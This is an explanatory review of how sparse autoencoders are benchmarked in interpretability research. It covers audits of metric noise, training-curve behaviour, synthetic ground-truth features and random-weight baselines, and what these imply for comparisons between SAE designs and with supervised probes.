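- Spurious correlation removal (SCR): the researcher trains a probe for a profession on data in which, say, all the doctors are men, so the probe partly relies on gender. She then sets the N entries most associated with gender to zero and measures how much of the lost accuracy returns.
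- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP): the researcher trains a probe for each of several professions and sets the N entries that matter most to one of them to zero. If that probe loses 0.12 in accuracy and the others lose 0.03 on average, the score is 0.09.

Most earlier work compared SAEs by how well they reconstruct activations with a given number of active entries. *SAEBench* points out that an infinitely large dictionary could in theory do this perfectly with one active entry at a time, but nobody would learn anything from it.

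In their best-known result, the Matryoshka SAE did best on five of the eight metrics at the usual levels of sparsity, although its reconstructions were slightly worse than those of some other designs. This SAE uses nested dictionaries, trained so that the first entries have to reconstruct the activation by themselves. The team also acknowledged that some of their metrics were noisy and that simpler methods outperform SAEs on several of the tasks.

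### Running the same test twice

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026), who had helped develop SAEBench, audited both versions of sparse probing, automated interpretability, RAVEL, SCR and TPP. He first ran each test five times on one public SAE with about 65,000 entries, changing only the random seed, so any differences between the runs came from the test.

| Test | Standard deviation | Mean | Deviation as a share of the mean | Minimum reliable difference |
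|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 datasets, one entry | 0.001 | 0.763 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, Disentangle | 0.001 | 0.706 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.004 | 0.839 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
| Five datasets, one entry | 0.009 | 0.722 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
| RAVEL, Cause | 0.019 | 0.676 | 2.8% | 0.075 |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.008 | 0.174 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
| TPP, N = 50 | 0.021 | 0.094 | 23% | 0.083 |

TPP was the noisiest test. With N = 10, which Chanin treats as the standard setting, the standard deviation was 39% of the mean.

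RAVEL's Disentangle score had a standard deviation of only 0.001 across runs, but the two scores it averages varied much more. The standard deviation was 0.019 for Cause, which measures how often the swap changes the target attribute, and 0.018 for Iso, which measures how well the swap leaves other attributes unchanged. If Cause and Iso varied independently, their average would have a standard deviation of about 0.013. Runs with higher Cause scores must therefore have tended to have lower Iso scores. Researchers can compare Disentangle scores from single runs, but a small difference in Cause may be noise.

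The last column of the table shows how far apart two SAEs must score, with one run each, before the gap is reliable at the 95% level. If s is the standard deviation of one score, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of s√2. Since Chanin estimated s from only five runs, he multiplies this by 2.78, the value for a t-test with four degrees of freedom, instead of the usual 1.96:

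minimum reliable difference = 2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93 s

Suppose one SAE scores 0.74 and another 0.72 on sparse probing with five datasets and one entry. With s = 0.009, the threshold is 3.93 × 0.009 = 0.035, so the 0.02 gap is not evidence that the first SAE is better. On the 113 datasets, the threshold is 0.004, and the same gap would be reliable.

By Chanin's formula, averaging three runs per SAE lowers the threshold to about 2.3 times s, and averaging five lowers it to about 1.5 times s (0.020 and 0.013 in the example). The paper gives 1.6 and 1.0 times s, but these values do not follow from its formula and would make small gaps look more reliable than they are.

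The threshold covers only the noise in the test, not the variation from training the same SAE design again. In *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, the RAVEL score had a standard deviation of 0.9 points over five training runs. By the same calculation, two SAEs trained once each would have to differ by about 3.5 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. If scores vary as much between training runs for the SAE in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, its drop of 1.6 points with the larger training budget could easily be chance.

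### Scores during training

For the second part of the audit, Chanin trained four SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens and scored them at 27 points during training. Two were Matryoshka SAEs and two used BatchTopK, a standard design that keeps only the largest activations in each batch. Most scores rose as training continued, but TPP and SCR fell in all four SAEs when the tests removed 50 or more entries. SCR also fell in both BatchTopK SAEs at the standard setting of 10 entries removed (N = 10).

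Chanin takes a score that falls during training as a clear sign of a bad metric, since it implies that less training gives a better SAE. But training curves alone cannot show that the metric is bad. An SAE could get better at reconstruction while spreading each concept over more entries, and a lower score for isolating concepts would then be correct. *SAEBench* had suggested something similar to explain why most designs got worse at SCR as their dictionaries grew.

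The scores also differed in how well they separated the four SAEs. On the 113 datasets, the spread between SAEs was five to seven times as large as the random variation from one checkpoint to the next. It was about four times as large for the original sparse probing with one entry, 2.6 times for Disentangle and 1.8 times for automated interpretability. Chanin attributes the larger suite's success to its many datasets and its use of cross-validation to tune each probe.

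Researchers usually compare SAEs that are much more alike than these. Chanin therefore trained four variants of the Matryoshka SAE that differed in a single training setting, with three training runs for each. He divided the variation in each score into differences between variants, differences between training runs of one variant, and changes from checkpoint to checkpoint. He called a score reliable if differences between variants made up more than 20% of the total variation. Fewer than one in 1,000 simulations of pure noise exceeded that threshold.

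Only seven of the 34 scores passed. Four of these measure reconstruction or the share of entries in use, and the other three are Disentangle and the 113-dataset test with one entry and with five. Many of the scores come from the same test at different settings, so the 27 failures are not independent. Some may also have failed because the four variants are about equally good. Either way, someone who uses these scores to choose between similar SAEs will often be choosing at random.

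For nine of the 34 scores, each of the three training runs produced a different winner. That is fewer than the roughly 13 expected if winners were picked at random, and Chanin does not count it as separate evidence.

### Data with known features

To find out whether a score tracks quality, a researcher needs activations whose features she knows. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, generate such activations without a language model:

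1. They give each of 16,384 features a random direction in a space of 768 dimensions. The directions overlap slightly because there are far more of them than dimensions.
2. For each sample, they decide which features are active, about 34 on average. A few features are common and most are rare. Two thirds of them form trees, like "animal", "dog" and "golden retriever", in which a feature can be active only if the one above it is.
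3. They multiply the direction of each active feature by a random strength and add up the results, plus a constant offset.

They then train SAEs with 4,096 dictionary entries on these activations. They chose a dictionary smaller than the number of features, which they assume is also the case for real models.

Two measures compare the entries with the true features. The first pairs entries one-to-one with true features and averages the cosine similarities between their directions, so it is 1 if every entry points exactly along its paired feature. The second treats each entry as a detector for the feature it matches best and calculates the detector's F1 score.

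SAEs that reconstructed activations better did not always recover the true features better. Matryoshka SAEs scored best on both ground-truth measures despite poor reconstructions. SAEs that pick their active entries one after another, using matching pursuit, had the best reconstructions but recovered the features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the features overlap more, these SAEs reconstructed the activations better and recovered the features less well.

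*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) found a similar mismatch with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions. All four SAE designs reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of which were among the most common. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

For his audit, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on the synthetic data from SynthSAEBench and built artificial versions of sparse probing, TPP and SCR. One sparse probing task was to tell whether feature 1,347 is active. He couldn't test automated interpretability or RAVEL this way, because the synthetic features have no meaning in any language. The table shows how closely each score's ranking of the SAEs matched the ranking by the first measure of truth, where 1 is the same order and −1 is the reverse order. It also shows what happened to each score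 when he trained the four SAEs on Gemma.

| Test | Entries used | Correlation with the truth | During training on Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 1 | 0.70 | rose in all four |
| TPP | 10 | −0.03 | rose in all four |
| TPP | 100 | 0.46 | fell in all four |
| TPP | 500 | 0.60 | fell in all four |
| SCR | 10 | 0.65 | fell in two |
| SCR | 100 | −0.15 | fell in all four |
| SCR | 500 | −0.64 | fell in all four |

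No setting of TPP passed both tests. With 10 entries, its score improved during training but was unrelated to the ground truth. With 100 or 500 entries, the score tracked the ground truth moderately well but fell during training. SCR with many entries failed both tests.

The evidence against SCR with 10 entries is less clear, because its scores tracked the ground truth almost as well as sparse probing did. Chanin rejects it partly because it scored 11 of the 35 trained SAEs above a perfect SAE he built from the true features. He also repeated the test on three variants of the synthetic data, where the correlation ranged from 0.90 to −0.10. Each correlation comes from only five trained SAEs, so the wide range is weak evidence by itself.

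Sparse probing is the best supported of the three, but it is poor at distinguishing good SAEs from one another. With 16 entries, almost every trained SAE reached an accuracy above 0.99 on single features, although their scores on the first ground-truth measure ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Chanin tested the general procedure on synthetic tasks, not the 113 datasets themselves. The synthetic features are also linear directions by construction, while a real model's features may not be. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso warn that real networks may have other properties that nobody has thought to include in synthetic tests.

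### Dictionaries with random parts

A score could also be high for reasons unrelated to what an SAE has learned. To check this, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with one part fixed at random values and the rest free to learn:

- Frozen decoder: every entry keeps a random direction. The encoder, which decides when an entry is active, is trained as usual.
- Soft-frozen decoder: the directions start at random and can move, but only as long as their cosine similarity with the starting point stays at 0.8 or more.
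- Frozen encoder: random weights determine what each entry responds to. Training sets only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

If the usual scores reflect learned features, a fully trained SAE should score far higher than all three baselines. The table gives the results for a BatchTopK SAE with 73,728 entries at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, averaged over three seeds. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces. Guessing would score 0.5 on the two probing tests.

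| Dictionary | Explained variance | Probing, one entry | Probing, five entries | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

Automated interpretability was tested in a single run on 200 entries per dictionary. The soft-frozen decoder scored 0.88 and the fully trained SAE scored 0.90. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of the entries scored above 0.7.

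No single baseline matched fully trained SAEs on every score, although Korznikov and colleagues write that their baselines "match" them. The frozen decoder came close on probing with one entry but was far behind on RAVEL, while the soft-frozen decoder came close on RAVEL but was far behind on probing with five entries. They also tested all the differences across two models and three layers, and the fully trained SAE was better by a statistically significant margin in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing with one entry and 20 of 30 for RAVEL.

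The RAVEL comparison is informative only at layer 12. At layer 19 of Gemma and layer 16 of Llama 3 8B, the fully trained SAEs scored between 0.51 and 0.53 and the baselines between 0.48 and 0.52. An edit that does nothing scores about 0.5, so a baseline could nearly match the trained SAEs at these layers without having any effect.

The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. Each entry must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, which lets it turn by up to 37 degrees. An entry that starts at right angles to a true feature can therefore reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it, compared with about 0.02 for a typical pair of random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that almost certainly no entry can turn far enough to point exactly along a given feature, but entries can still learn a good deal about it.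 Under a stricter limit of 0.95, which still allows a similarity of 0.31, the RAVEL score fell from 0.728 to 0.681.

Another experiment by Chanin explains why the frozen decoder did well on probing. He shuffled the directions of a trained SAE so that each entry had the wrong one. The scores for automated interpretability and both versions of sparse probing barely changed, because these tests use only the entries' activations, not their directions. The RAVEL score fell from 0.697 to 0.290. Freezing the decoder therefore doesn't restrict the part of the SAE that probing tests, so the frozen encoder is the fairer baseline for probing. With five entries, that baseline scored 0.118 lower than the fully trained SAE.

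Chanin also tested an SAE with entirely random weights and a single threshold, which he set so that the usual number of entries was active. It scored below the trained SAE on all six tests, but its accuracy on sparse probing was still 0.744, compared with 0.858 for the trained SAE. A dictionary that has learned nothing can therefore get a seemingly good score, because a large dictionary will contain some entries that happen to correlate with a concept, and the probe picks out the best of them.

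One possible objection to the random baselines is that SAEs may represent concepts by groups of entries, in which case tests of single entries would miss what they learn. Korznikov and colleagues reply that researchers label and steer single entries, so single entries should have a meaning. They add that even with five entries, the best baseline was only 3–8% behind. They describe their results as a criticism of current evaluation methods, not a verdict against SAEs. They recommend that anyone proposing a new design also train the three baselines and report the gap on each metric.

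### Which comparisons the audits affect

The audits mostly weaken claims that one SAE design is slightly better than another, such as the case for Matryoshka SAEs. Matryoshka SAEs led on five of eight metrics, but two of those are SCR and TPP, and Chanin did not audit a third, feature absorption. That leaves RAVEL and sparse probing. Matryoshka SAEs also came closest to the true features in the synthetic data, which is separate evidence for them. The conclusion that they are better is still plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the lead on five metrics suggests.

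The much larger gaps between SAEs and supervised methods need separate treatment, because they come from different tests.

The audits give no reason to think that noise caused the SAEs' losses in probing. Kantamneni and colleagues scored both kinds of probe against known labels, on the suite that did best in the audit. On the synthetic data, where the true features are known, logistic regression also beat the best SAEs, with an F1 of 0.974 against about 0.88. Part of that gap exists because logistic regression learned from labels and the SAEs did not. Smith and colleagues' test of harmful requests also used known labels, so doubts about proxies do not apply to it.

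For interventions, the random baselines make SAEs look worse. A nearly random dictionary matched a trained one on RAVEL at layer 12, which suggests that the trained mask accounts for much of the score. This fits the finding by Mueller and colleagues that a mask over SAE entries did no better than one over plain neurons. Noise matters more for the exact size of the gap between SAEs and neurons. On RAVEL's attributes, the SAEs were only 1 to 4 points behind, and retraining an SAE might change its score by that much. The gaps of 6 to 14 points on multiple-choice questions are harder to explain by noise.

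Neither audit covers steering. Chanin excluded AxBench because it is not specific to SAEs, and Korznikov and colleagues did not steer with their random dictionaries. AxBench's gap between the SAE and prompting is far too large to be noise over 500 concepts. The open questions about that result concern the descriptions, the choice of entries and the judge.

The shuffled directions help explain why Wang and colleagues found only a weak link between how interpretable an SAE is and how well it steers. Their interpretability score depends on when a dictionary entry is active, whereas steering uses the entry's direction, so an SAE can score well on interpretability and still steer badly.
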